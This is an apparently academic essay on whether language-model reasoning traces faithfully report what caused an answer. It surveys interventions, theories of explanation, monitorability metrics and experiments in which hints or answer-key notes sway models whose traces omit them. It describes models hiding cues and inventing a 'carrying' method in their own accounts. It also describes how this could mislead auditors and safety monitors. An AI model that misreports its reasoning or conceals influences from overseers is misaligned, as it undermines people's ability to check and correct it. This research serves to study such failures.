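Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran an interchange test on written steps. They gave two small Qwen3 models lists of facts about invented words, in the form "The r of X is Y", and questions that required two to six look-ups. The models had to write each intermediate result after "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on. For each step, the researchers changed one fact so that the step had a different result, and recorded the model's internal state as it wrote that result. They then copied this state into the original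 run at the same step and checked whether the final answer changed to the one the altered step implied.

When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane copied the state in the model with 4 billion parameters, the answer changed to the predicted one in 76.9 per cent of cases, compared with about 11 per cent when they copied it into a random position. Editing the written step changed the answer to the predicted one in 88.2 per cent. They conclude that text editing overstates how faithful the steps are. But part of the gap may come from their method, because they changed one layer at a time and information about the original step could still reach later tokens through the layers below.

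The smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did worse. Its overall rate was 54.8 per cent, falling from 68.4 per cent on questions with two look-ups to 29.7 per cent on questions with six. The larger model's rate stayed between 75 and 79 per cent. Both models' rates cover only runs in which the model gave the right answer in the required format, which the smaller model did in fewer than half of its attempts.

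This experiment avoids the problem of overly powerful maps because the researchers copied whole internal states instead of training a map. It also avoids having to interpret prose, because the fixed format and invented facts determine the causal model in advance. But it tests only whether the model uses what it writes, so the model in the sum example would score zero no matter how accurate its trace was.

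Other recent experiments test the link between text and computation more loosely. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares a model answering directly with the same model reasoning in writing. Removing the internal features that were active in both cases affected the reasoning run almost as much as removing all the features active in it. This suggests that the two ways of answering share much of their computation, but the experiment doesn't test whether the written steps describe that computation correctly. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a method from Tutek and colleagues (2025) that removes the information in a reasoning step from the model's parameters to test whether the model was using it. Such experiments can show that a step matters without showing that the steps are connected in the way the trace describes.

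Developers could also do the reverse and train the network to fit the description. Geiger and colleagues did this in 2022 by swapping internal states during training and rewarding the network for giving the output that a chosen causal model predicted. For their tiny true-or-false network, one update raised the accuracy from 81.25 to 100 per cent without changing any of its ordinary answers. In principle, the same method could teach a language model to add in the way its traces describe, but the developers would first have to write a causal model of that process.

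## The view that the right level of detail depends on the reader

Several descriptions of the same network can pass the test of causal abstraction, and the test doesn't determine which one a trace should give. Some philosophers think the right choice depends on who wants the explanation and why. Bas van Fraassen illustrated this with N. R. Hanson's example of a road death. A doctor might attribute the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake, and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the corner.

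Van Fraassen concluded that relevance changes from one conversation to another. Critics replied that if nothing limits what can be relevant, anything can explain anything. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, avoid this problem by requiring an explanation to cite a cause. In their view, the doctor, barrister, carriage-builder and planner all cite parts of the same causal story. Each picks the part that helps a particular audience, such as a jury or a team of engineers, make a decision.

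### How the account works

A listener asks why something happened, and a speaker answers "because ...". The listener assigns a probability to each of several possible causal situations, each consisting of a causal model and the actual values of its variables. He must also choose an action, and the reward for each action depends on the situation.

"Because X" is true in a situation if X was an actual cause of the outcome there. Harding and colleagues accept almost any definition of an actual cause, as long as two causes that were each enough both count. A literal-minded listener rules out every situation in which the speaker's statement is false, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. If s is the actual situation, m the statement and R the reward, the statement's value to him is

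U(m, s) = Σₐ π₀(a | m) × R(a, s)

where π₀(a | m) is the probability that he chooses action a after hearing m. The speaker picks the statement with the highest U(m, s) − Cost(m). The cost covers the effort of producing and understanding it.

For example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Alice is explaining the fire to Bob. The fire needed both the thatch and the drought. Bob knows about both, but not whether either can cause a fire. He lives nearby under a thatched roof and is deciding whether to replace it. "Because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" are both true and equally informative, but only the thatch matters to Bob's decision, so Alice should mention the thatch.

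A more sophisticated listener also asks why the speaker chose this statement and not another. He weights each situation by how likely she would have been to make the statement in it:

P(s | m) ∝ Prior(s) × P(speaker says m | s)

An explanation is as good as the improvement it makes to this listener's decision:

Goodness(m, s) = Σₐ π(a | m) × R(a, s) − Σₐ π(a) × R(a, s)

The first sum is his expected reward after hearing the explanation, and the second is his expected reward without it. If the result is negative, the speaker should not have given the explanation.

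### Why "red" is better than "scarlet"

Harding and colleagues use this account to derive what proportionality implies about Yablo's pigeon. Bob has seen the pigeon peck at a scarlet target and wants to buy more targets that it will peck at, but he doesn't know whether it also pecks at crimson or blue ones. The table shows which explanations would be true in each case and which one Alice would choose.

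| The pigeon pecks at | True explanations | Alice's choice |
|---|---|---|
| scarlet only | "scarlet" | "scarlet" |
| scarlet and crimson | "scarlet", "red" | "red" |
| scarlet and blue | "scarlet", "scarlet or blue" | "scarlet or blue" |
| all three | all of these, and "coloured" | "coloured" |

Suppose Bob considers the four cases equally likely and earns a reward of 1 only if he buys exactly the right colours. In fact, the pigeon pecks at scarlet and crimson. If he takes Alice literally, "scarlet" leaves all four cases open, while "red" leaves two, so "red" gives him a better chance of choosing correctly.

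If he also considers what else she could have said, he can infer from "red" that blue doesn't work, because otherwise she would have said "coloured". His expected reward rises from 1/4 to 1, so the goodness of "red" is 3/4. If she said "scarlet", he would conclude that only scarlet works and buy the wrong targets, so the goodness of "scarlet" is −1/4. This supports Blanchard's view that "scarlet" naturally suggests "and no other colour".

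The effort of making a statement can change what a listener infers. If "scarlet or blue" is too cumbersome to say, Alice might say "scarlet" in the third case too, and Bob could no longer conclude that only scarlet works.

"Red" is preferable to "scarlet" only because Bob needs to know every colour that works. If he only wanted to know whether to reuse the scarlet target, "red" would be no more useful than "scarlet". Harding and colleagues accept that the best explanation for a listener with unusual beliefs or interests may lack the usual virtues.

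### A pupil and an auditor

Suppose the model in the sum example is asked whether 36 + 59 is at least 80, and the prompt contains the note. The total and the note are each enough to make the model answer yes, so both are actual causes.

One reader is a pupil checking her homework. She forgot to carry and got 85, so she is right that the total is at least 80, but her sum is wrong. She won't find her mistake by reading "The total is at least 80" because she needs the actual total, 95. That is more detail than proportionality requires.

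The other reader is an auditor deciding whether to approve the model for marking homework. She knows that the prompt contains a note and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the model ignores notes. She gets 1 if she approves the model and it ignores notes, −1 if she approves it and it follows them, and 0 if she rejects it. Without a trace, she approves it and gets −1. A trace that mentions only the total leaves her decision unchanged, so its goodness is 0. A trace that gives the note as a cause leads her to reject the model, so its goodness is 1.

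| Trace | Use to the pupil | Use to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| "The total is at least 80, so yes." | doesn't reveal her mistake | none |
| "The total is 95, so yes." | reveals her mistake | none |
| "The note gave yes as the answer, so yes." | can't check her sum | shows that the model follows notes |
| "The total is 95, and the note also said yes. Either was enough." | reveals her mistake, with an extra sentence | shows that the model follows notes |

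If the sum is 36 + 39, both readers need to know about the note. The pupil has to know that the "yes" didn't come from the arithmetic.

The pupil might benefit most from "6 and 9 make 15, write 5 and carry 1", which shows her exactly where she went wrong. This explanation is false of the model, but the formula for goodness doesn't penalize falsehood because it counts only what the listener does after hearing the statement. When applied to traces, the account therefore must separately require that the trace be true. Usefulness can then determine which truths to include.

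### When the speaker doesn't know the decision

A speaker often can't tell what the listener wants to decide. Harding and colleagues suggest that she imagine him playing a manipulation game. He chooses one factor to change, chance then sets the circumstances, and he scores a point if changing that factor would reverse the outcome. His expected reward for choosing factor X is

R(X) = the total probability of the circumstances in which changing X would reverse the outcome.

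Suppose a fire needs both thatch and drought, 10 per cent of houses are thatched, and there is a drought 80 per cent of the time. Changing the roof makes a difference 80 per cent of the time and changing the weather 10 per cent, so the speaker should cite the thatch. If either cause were enough, the figures would be 20 per cent for the roof and 90 per cent for the weather, so she should cite the drought. This fits experiments in which people tend to cite the unusual cause when an outcome needed both, and the usual one when either was enough.

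The game gives a worrying result for the sum example. Suppose 1 per cent of prompts contain a note and half of all prompts have a total of at least 80. Changing the total would reverse the answer 99 per cent of the time, but adding or removing the note would reverse it only 50 per cent of the time. A speaker with no particular reader in mind would therefore cite the total and omit the note. Because notes are rare, the auditor would miss the cause she was looking for.

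### Why expect more of a model than of a person?

The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that people already accept incomplete explanations from one another, so we shouldn't expect complete ones from language models. A difficult decision can depend on a huge number of factors. The person making it may be unaware of some of them, and listing the rest might take far too many words.

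He also questions experiments that test whether the answer depends only on the trace. Suppose a machine took control of your voice, made you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then let you finish the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". If you said "French", you would contradict the explanation you were forced to give, but you would be telling the truth. A model that ignores an error planted in its trace may be doing the same.

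This is a good argument against demanding a complete list of influences, but it doesn't show which omissions are acceptable. We also accept incomplete explanations from a judge, but not one that leaves out a bribe. nostalgebraist expects traces to become unfaithful if training rewards models for hiding their reasoning. He recommends treating traces as a useful but fallible way to interpret models.

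### Enough detail to predict the model

A more definite standard is simulatability, which requires an explanation to help an observer predict what the model will do on other inputs. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) similarly say that a trace has enough detail in practice if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction. They add that such a trace may still leave out a cue in the prompt.

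*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a two-phase test. An observer sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts the model's answer to the related question. The observer then sees the model's explanation and predicts again. The explanation is useful if the second prediction is more accurate. This test is a case of the communication-first account in which the action is a guess about the model's answer and the reward is 1 for a correct guess.

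Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the normalised gain is 30 per cent. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether each of two similar patients had heart disease. Five models, at least three of them among the 18, acted as observers. The normalised gain ranged from 11 to 36.5 per cent. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users.

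But depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Simulatability leaves open which related questions to ask and which observer to use. In the sum example, a trace that mentions only the total may be enough if none of the related questions contains a note, but not if some do. Mayne and colleagues say that their method leaves the choice of questions to the researcher. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports that training traces to be predictive gave a gain of 35 points on questions about cues but only 2 points on more general ones. The two figures use different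 measures, so their ratio means little, but it was clearly harder to prepare a trace for the general questions.

The observer matters because people and models bring their own knowledge to the predictions they make. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that it is hard to ensure that people base their predictions on the explanation and not on what they already know about the world. Comparing predictions with and without the explanation helps, since the observer has the same knowledge both times. But if a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, an observer predicting how the model will compare a pea with a dollar bill also needs to know the model's estimate of the dollar bill's weight. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor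 must be a person or a language model acting as a judge.

An explanation can also mention everything relevant without helping anyone predict. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would this change your answer?* that Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function's output in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min". After they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30.

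They then asked other models to predict the effects of many such edits, with and without tools that read a model's internal state. None of the three tools improved the predictions. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But when the researchers checked one tool's outputs, they found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect. This supports requiring a trace to state what the answer depended on, not just mention the right topics.

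### Legibility and coverage

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, take the reader to be the person who wrote the prompt. They have a language model give each trace separate scores from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether that person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

In one of their examples, the task is to find the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A trace that only gives √25 = 5 scores 2 for coverage because it skips the steps leading to 25. A trace with all the arithmetic but no mention of Pythagoras' theorem scores 3. A full derivation in German, answering a question in English, scores 4 for coverage and 0 for legibility.

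Emmons and colleagues applied the scores to correct answers on hard benchmarks, where they expected models to need their traces. Five models averaged 95 to 99 per cent of the maximum for coverage and more than 97 per cent for legibility. These scores don't show that the traces were faithful, which Emmons and colleagues say is a separate question.

They define coverage partly by the reasoning the model needed and partly by what the user would need. In the sum example, the story about carrying would give the pupil everything she needs and probably score 4, even though the model never carries and the trace omits the note. Using only hard tasks reduces this risk, because a model is less likely to find the answer without writing out its reasoning, but a note containing the answer would make even a hard task easy.

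### Readers who don't know what to ask

A trace that addresses only the questions its reader already has will leave out problems the reader has never thought of. If the auditor has never considered that a model might follow notes, she gives that situation a probability of zero, and under the formula above no statement can raise it. Harding and colleagues assume that all the situations the listener considers contain the same variables. They acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a new variable, but leave this for future work.

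A trace may also have many readers. Harding and colleagues can handle several possible decisions by weighting each reward by its probability. Suppose one reader in a hundred is the auditor and the rest are pupils. Mentioning the note is worth 1 to the auditor, so 0.01 on average. If the extra sentence lowers the reward by 0.02, the speaker should leave it out. A larger penalty for approving a bad model would reverse this result, but someone has to set the penalty. It also matters that readers can't recover a sentence the trace omits, whereas they can skip one they don't need.

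### Speakers who can't or won't help

Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker is fully cooperative and knows the actual causal situation. Listeners can learn from what she leaves out because she is cooperative. In one of their examples, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before. He asks Alice why Charlie is cross. She has time to give only one reason, and says Charlie is cross because Bob was late. Bob already knew that this was one cause, but he can infer that the birthday wasn't another, since Alice would have mentioned it instead.

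The auditor would reason in the same way. If she assumes that the model is cooperative, her confidence that it ignores notes will rise from 90 to 100 per cent when she reads a trace that mentions only the total. If the model is hiding its use of the note, the trace has made her more certain of something false, and she may cancel tests she would otherwise have run.

Even a cooperative model may not know why it gave an answer. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations helped observers more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and found that neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. The two studies used different tasks,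 so their results don't contradict each other, but neither comes close to showing that a model knows everything that caused its answer.

### Strevens's reply

Strevens thinks communicative conventions are a distraction from the explanatory facts. In *Depth*, he compares a philosopher who studies them to an astronomer who studies distortion in the atmosphere to see the stars more clearly. On this view, the explanation of the "yes" answer is the same for the auditor and the pupil, even though they need to hear different things.

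Harding and colleagues answer that we judge explanations by several apparently separate rules, such as citing unknown causes, avoiding redundancy and choosing the right level of detail. They argue that other theories have to assume these rules, whereas all of them follow from a single idea, usefulness to the listener. They add that a scientist who looks for an explanation without telling anyone is still trying to become able to answer a "why" question from a hypothetical listener with similar goals.

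Their derivations are impressive, but they don't refute Strevens. The pigeon example yields "red" because Bob needs to know exactly which colours work to make his decision, and Strevens could say that this shows only why "red" is useful. His objection matters less for traces. A trace is a communication, so even if the explanatory facts are the same for everyone, we still have to decide which of them to report. Harding and colleagues keep the causal facts independent of the listener, so the note is still relevant to the yes even when a reader's interests make it not worth mentioning.

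### Choosing a safety monitor as the reader

One could try to avoid the problem of different readers by writing every trace for a safety monitor, a person or program that looks for dangerous behaviour. This would settle the disagreement between the pupil and the auditor, because a monitor looking for the use of answer keys needs to know about the note, no matter how many pupils also read the trace.

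But monitors differ in what they know and can work out. Emmons and colleagues chose a human reader, which they expect to give a lower bound on how well monitors in general could do. They also acknowledge that the scoring model's abilities implicitly determine which steps a trace may skip. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer, Qwen3 235B's legibility score fell from 97.3 to 93.6 per cent. Most of the other scores changed much less, so the choice between these two scorers made little difference, but they are closely related models.

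Monitors also have different purposes, and one used to detect sabotage in computer code may not need a report about an answer key. Choosing a safety monitor as the reader therefore only partly settles the right level of detail. Developers would still have to specify what information the monitor has and which kinds of behaviour it must be able to detect. If they published those choices, different people could at least judge a trace by the same standard.

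## Must a trace say how a sum was actually computed?

The five positions disagree about whether a trace has to describe low-level operations. Addition is a good test case because researchers have traced how some language models do it. The sum example takes its numbers from one of these studies, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes "calc: 36+59=".

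### Two paths to 95

Most single neurons take part in many unrelated functions, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, built from 30 million components called features, to imitate part of Haiku. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many stand for something a person can name, such as "this number ends in 9". The researchers then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

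One path estimates the total by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the final digit. A feature for 6 + 9 acts like an entry in a memorised addition table and leads to "the sum ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together determine the answer. Neither path carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens. The invented model in the sum example is tidier, because its band path always finds the right ten, whereas Haiku's gives only an approximate size.

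To check this account, the Anthropic team intervened on the real model. When they reversed the features for a final 6, the final-digit path shut down, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. When they reversed the features for a final 9, it answered 91. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the size path and did not affect the final-digit path. It would be unwise to read much into the exact digits, because using the 9 twice would explain the 8 in 98 (9 + 9 = 18), but using the 6 twice would give 92, not 91.

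The 6 + 9 feature also works in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicts the year 1995, which amounts to adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

They also asked Haiku for the sum in ordinary conversation and then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. But when they traced how it had produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and that it developed its way of adding separately during training. If so, nothing in this process ensures that its explanation matches how it adds.

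These results come from one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small fraction of what the model does. The features also belong to the imitation network rather than to Haiku, so the interventions on Haiku itself are better evidence than the traced connections.

Studies of other models describe addition somewhat differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in a wide range of models, and argues that they form a structured process. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found neurons that respond to simple patterns in the numbers or the result, but no coherent algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) used probes on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and found that information about a sum becomes readable in a regular order from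 layer to layer, though probes don't show whether the model uses that information.

Separate circuits for each digit don't show that a model carries, though they may sound closer to the school method. For 36 + 59, the tens circuit has to produce a 9, not an 8, and it could do this using a carried 1 or a rough estimate of the total. Some of these accounts may describe similar computations in different terms, but each has to correctly predict the effects of interventions.

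### Three traces for one sum

Suppose a model adds as Haiku does, without relying on its trace, and someone asks it whether 36 + 59 is at least 80. The prompt contains no note. The table shows what each position implies about three traces.

| Position | "The total is 95, so yes." | "I added the numbers and got 95, so yes." | "6 and 9 make 15, write 5 and carry 1; that gives 95, so yes." |
|---|---|---|---|
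| Full disclosure | incomplete, because it omits the method | still incomplete | false about the method |
| Proportionality | enough | enough | false, because the total did not depend on a carry |
| Kairetic account | enough if adding is a black box | enough if adding is a black box | false, unless it is a harmless idealization |
| Causal abstraction | passes | passes | fails |
| Depends on the reader | enough for many readers | helps a reader who suspects copying | useful as a lesson, false as a report |

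The carrying story is unacceptable as a literal report under every position, so the disagreement is about the other two traces. Full disclosure would require the model to write something like "I estimated the total at about 92 and worked out separately that it ends in 5". That takes only about twenty tokens, but Haiku's reply suggests that Haiku has no access to this information. We can still require such a model not to make up a method, even though we can't expect it to report the real one.

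"I added the numbers" is informative, though it may look like a way of avoiding the question, because it would be false if the model had copied 95 from the prompt or recalled the whole sum from memory. There is good evidence that it is true of Haiku, because the same feature contributes to the result in sums, tables and citations that have little in common apart from the final digits.

The model can help the pupil who forgot to carry without giving a false report. It can say, "The total is 95; you can check it by adding the ones first and carrying the 1." This teaches her the method, and the model hasn't claimed to have used it.

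### Whether the carrying story is a harmless simplification

Someone could defend the carrying story as a harmless idealization in Strevens's sense, since carrying and Haiku's method both give 95.

The defence is better than it looks for this question. Without the carry, the schoolbook method gives 85, which is still at least 80, so the carry makes no difference to the "yes" even within the story. If the threshold were 90, or if the question were "What is 36 + 59?", the carry would decide the answer, and the story would contain an invented difference-maker. It would then not be an idealization, because it would add something relevant that never happened, whereas treating molecules as if they never collided removes something irrelevant.

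A more practical test is to ask which mistakes a reader would expect from each method. Someone who carries may forget to do so, and the answer will then be ten too low. This can happen only when the final digits add up to ten or more. If the model works as Haiku seems to, it will be out by ten whenever its rough estimate is wrong by more than five, whether or not there is anything to carry. (This assumes that it picks the number closest to its estimate that has the right final digit.)

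| Sum | What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 = 95 | someone who carries forgets the 1 | 85 |
| 41 + 52 = 93 | the rough estimate is 87 | 83 |
| 32 + 57 = 89 | the rough estimate is 95 | 99 |

A teacher who believed the carrying story would check the model's work on sums like the first and trust it on the other two. The story would therefore mislead her about where the model is likely to fail, even though it fits every correct answer. By this test it is a misstatement. It would be a harmless simplification only for readers who never used it to predict errors, and we can't assume that a trace will have only such readers.

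These predictions follow from the traced circuit, and someone would have to check them against Haiku's actual mistakes. Williams and colleagues recommend mapping where a model fails, as evidence of the algorithm it follows. Most language models add two-digit numbers competently, so researchers would probably need longer sums to find enough errors. Longer sums would also test the two-path account, because a rough size and a final digit don't determine the middle digits of a long number.

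The published interventions give only limited evidence against carrying. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with 9 + 9, the prediction went from 1995 to 1998. But 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both produce a carry of 1, so schoolbook addition would give the same change. Shutting down the final-digit path left the size path mostly intact, which is better evidence. If the tens depended on a carry from the ones, the size path should have been disrupted too.

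### Naming the state but not how the model found it

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found that the model uses two paths at once. On one, it works out that Dallas is in Texas and then combines Texas with the request for a capital to get Austin. On the other, it goes more directly from Dallas to Austin, using a learned association between the two cities.

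They checked the first path by swapping the state. They identified the California features on a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features instead, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals.

Texas is worth mentioning in a trace because changing the state changes the answer, and a reader who knows the capitals can predict how. The operations that led from "Dallas" to "Texas" are conditionally irrelevant along this path, because once the state is fixed, it doesn't matter how the model retrieved it. Mentioning the state also helps a reader find mistakes. If the model answered "Oklahoma City", a trace that placed Dallas in Oklahoma would show that the model was wrong about which state Dallas is in, not about that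 state's capital.

A trace for "What is 36 + 59?" can leave out the final digit 5, even though it is an intermediate result and changing it changes the answer in a predictable way. The answer 95 already tells the reader that the total ends in 5 and lies in the nineties. By contrast, the trace should mention Texas, because a reader who is unsure of the geography can't tell from "Austin" that the model went through it. The same applies to the total when the question is whether it is at least 80, since a bare "yes" doesn't reveal it.

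"Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" correctly describes part of how Haiku reached its answer, but it omits the direct association that also favoured "Austin". Swapping Texas for California shows that the state can determine the answer, but not how much each path contributed in the ordinary run, because the researchers promoted California as well as removing Texas. If the direct association alone would have produced "Austin", this is another case of two sufficient causes, and a trace that must report every important cause, as full disclosure requires, should mention both.

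### What a model is able to report

Perhaps this problem disappears if a model's answers depend on the same things it can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, provide the most direct evidence. They looked for the parts of a model's internal state that it is ready to put into words, then tested what those parts do. Most of the results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with further tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

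Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the hidden state at one layer would affect what the model writes now or later. They average this effect over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂(final hidden state) / ∂(hidden state at this layer)

Multiplying a hidden state by J, and then by the matrix that normally turns the final state into token scores, ranks words by how strongly the state tends to make the model say them. Because of the averaging, a word can rank highly even if the model is not about to say it. Typically, only about 25 of these words are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the model's internal state the J-space.

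The J-space often contains intermediate facts like Texas. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in the two larger models.

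The researchers also tested whether the reportable part of the model's representation made the difference to its answer. They split the representation of each intermediate fact into a J-space part, typically 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part produced the expected new answer on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest did so on 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when they held the J-space part fixed. In two-step questions, then, what made the difference was largely what the model could report.

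In other tasks they diverged. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in a particular language, or with lines of a particular length, and varied what it had to do with them.

| Information | Task | In the J-space? | Effect of swapping it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage is in Spanish | name a famous author in its language | yes | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| The passage is in Spanish | continue the passage | yes | none, the model keeps writing Spanish |
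| A line has about 46 characters | state the length | yes | 46 becomes 65 |
| A line has about 46 characters | continue with lines of the same width | no | none |

In the second row, the model could report the language, but the reportable copy did not affect the continuation. After the swap from Spanish to French, the model named French when asked for the language but carried on in Spanish when asked to continue. Without the swap, the trace "I continued in Spanish because the passage is in Spanish" would still be true, since the passage's language did affect the continuation by another internal route, but it would be true partly by luck.

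The last row shows the opposite case. The model broke its lines at roughly the right width, so it must have been tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space unless the task called for one. So we can't define what a trace should state as whatever the model can report, because any omission would then be acceptable as long as the model kept the relevant cause out of the J-space. The result is also somewhat encouraging, because asking about the length was enough to make it reportable.

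In one arithmetic example from the study, Opus 4.5 is given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and answers 49. The lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 rising to the top at successively later layers, and further interventions confirmed that the model used the values in this order. The lens shows these running totals, which a trace could easily include, but not the operations that produced them.

The evidence is too thin to conclude that results are reportable and operations are not. The lens can identify only things that have a single-token word, and "the sum ends in 5" has none. Swaps involving number words also worked poorly in a broader test. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or that the lens may miss the form in which the model represents them.

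### Experiments that could settle the dispute

An interchange intervention could show directly whether a model carries. Researchers would run the model on 36 + 59 but replace its internal representation of the final digits with the one from a run on 31 + 52, leaving the rough-size path alone. The new final digits, 1 and 2, add up to 3, with no carry. If the tens depend on a carry from the ones, the model should answer 83, since 3 + 5 is 8. If the size comes from a separate path, the model should answer 93, since the rough size is still that of 36 + 59. Researchers would need to choose in advance how to locate the final digits, and repeat the test on many pairs of sums where only one sum produces a carry.

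They should also run it on a model that writes out its steps before answering, because Haiku described carrying only after it had answered. If a model first writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", the written 1 may determine the tens digit. The carrying story could then be true of the process as a whole, even if the model still looks up 6 + 9 in a memorised table. Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence that writing out steps changes how a model works. Suppressing the J-space harmed a model's answers to school mathematics problems much more when the model answered directly than when it wrote out its reasoning. They think the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

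Researchers could test whether the model relies on the carry it wrote by changing "carry 1" to "carry 0" and checking whether the answer falls from 95 to 85. A fall would show that it does. An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because the model might have corrected the mistake.

These tests would show whether a trace about carrying is true, but not whether a trace that says only "I added the numbers" leaves out too much. We could test that in the same way as the simulatability studies. One group of observers would learn only that the model added the numbers, and another would also get an accurate description of its two paths. Both groups would then predict the model's answers to long or unusual sums, including some it gets wrong. If the second group did clearly better, Barez and colleagues would have a good case for requiring a trace to describe how the model added, since they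 want a complete trace to help people predict the model's behaviour. If the two groups did equally well, the description would have no demonstrated value for prediction, and it would be right to omit it under proportionality.

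## Must a trace mention a hint that changed the answer?

Researchers can test whether a trace mentions a hint by asking a model the same question twice, once without the hint and once with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether the second trace mentions the hint. This test doesn't require looking inside the network.

acknowledgment rate = traces that acknowledge the cue ÷ answers that switched to the cued option

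### What the cue experiments found

Turpin and colleagues ran early experiments of this kind in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they used hints such as attributing an answer to an authority figure, and found that these hints swayed models whose traces never mentioned them. Developers had not yet started training models to reason at length before answering, so it was natural to hope that newer models would mention such hints more often.

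In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two newer models by putting six kinds of cue into multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. The traces that omitted the cue were longer than those that acknowledged it, so lack of space is unlikely to explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit cues more often, fewer than 2 per cent of the traces acknowledged the cue.

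Young repeated the experiment with 12 models that he classes as open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. He put 498 questions to each model, once without a cue and once with each of six cues that pointed to a wrong option. Five of the cues added text to the prompt, and with these the models switched to the cued option 10,276 times. The sixth moved the cued option to first place, which seldom changed the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7 per cent of the traces from the 10,276 switches as relying on the cue to reach the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

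Young's second classifier accepted any trace with a telltale phrase such as "professor believes" and passed the rest to a panel of three other language models. With this classifier, the overall rate was 82.6 per cent. The two classifiers' results differed most for cues that work by social pressure.

| Cue in the prompt | Sonnet 4's count | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
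| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata tags give this as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The figures for the professor suggest that many traces mention his opinion without giving it as a reason. A trace might read "the professor says B, but let me work it out", and then reach B by an argument the model would not otherwise have made. Such a trace mentions the cue but implies that it had no influence. A trace therefore has to report that the cue affected the answer, not just that the prompt contained it.

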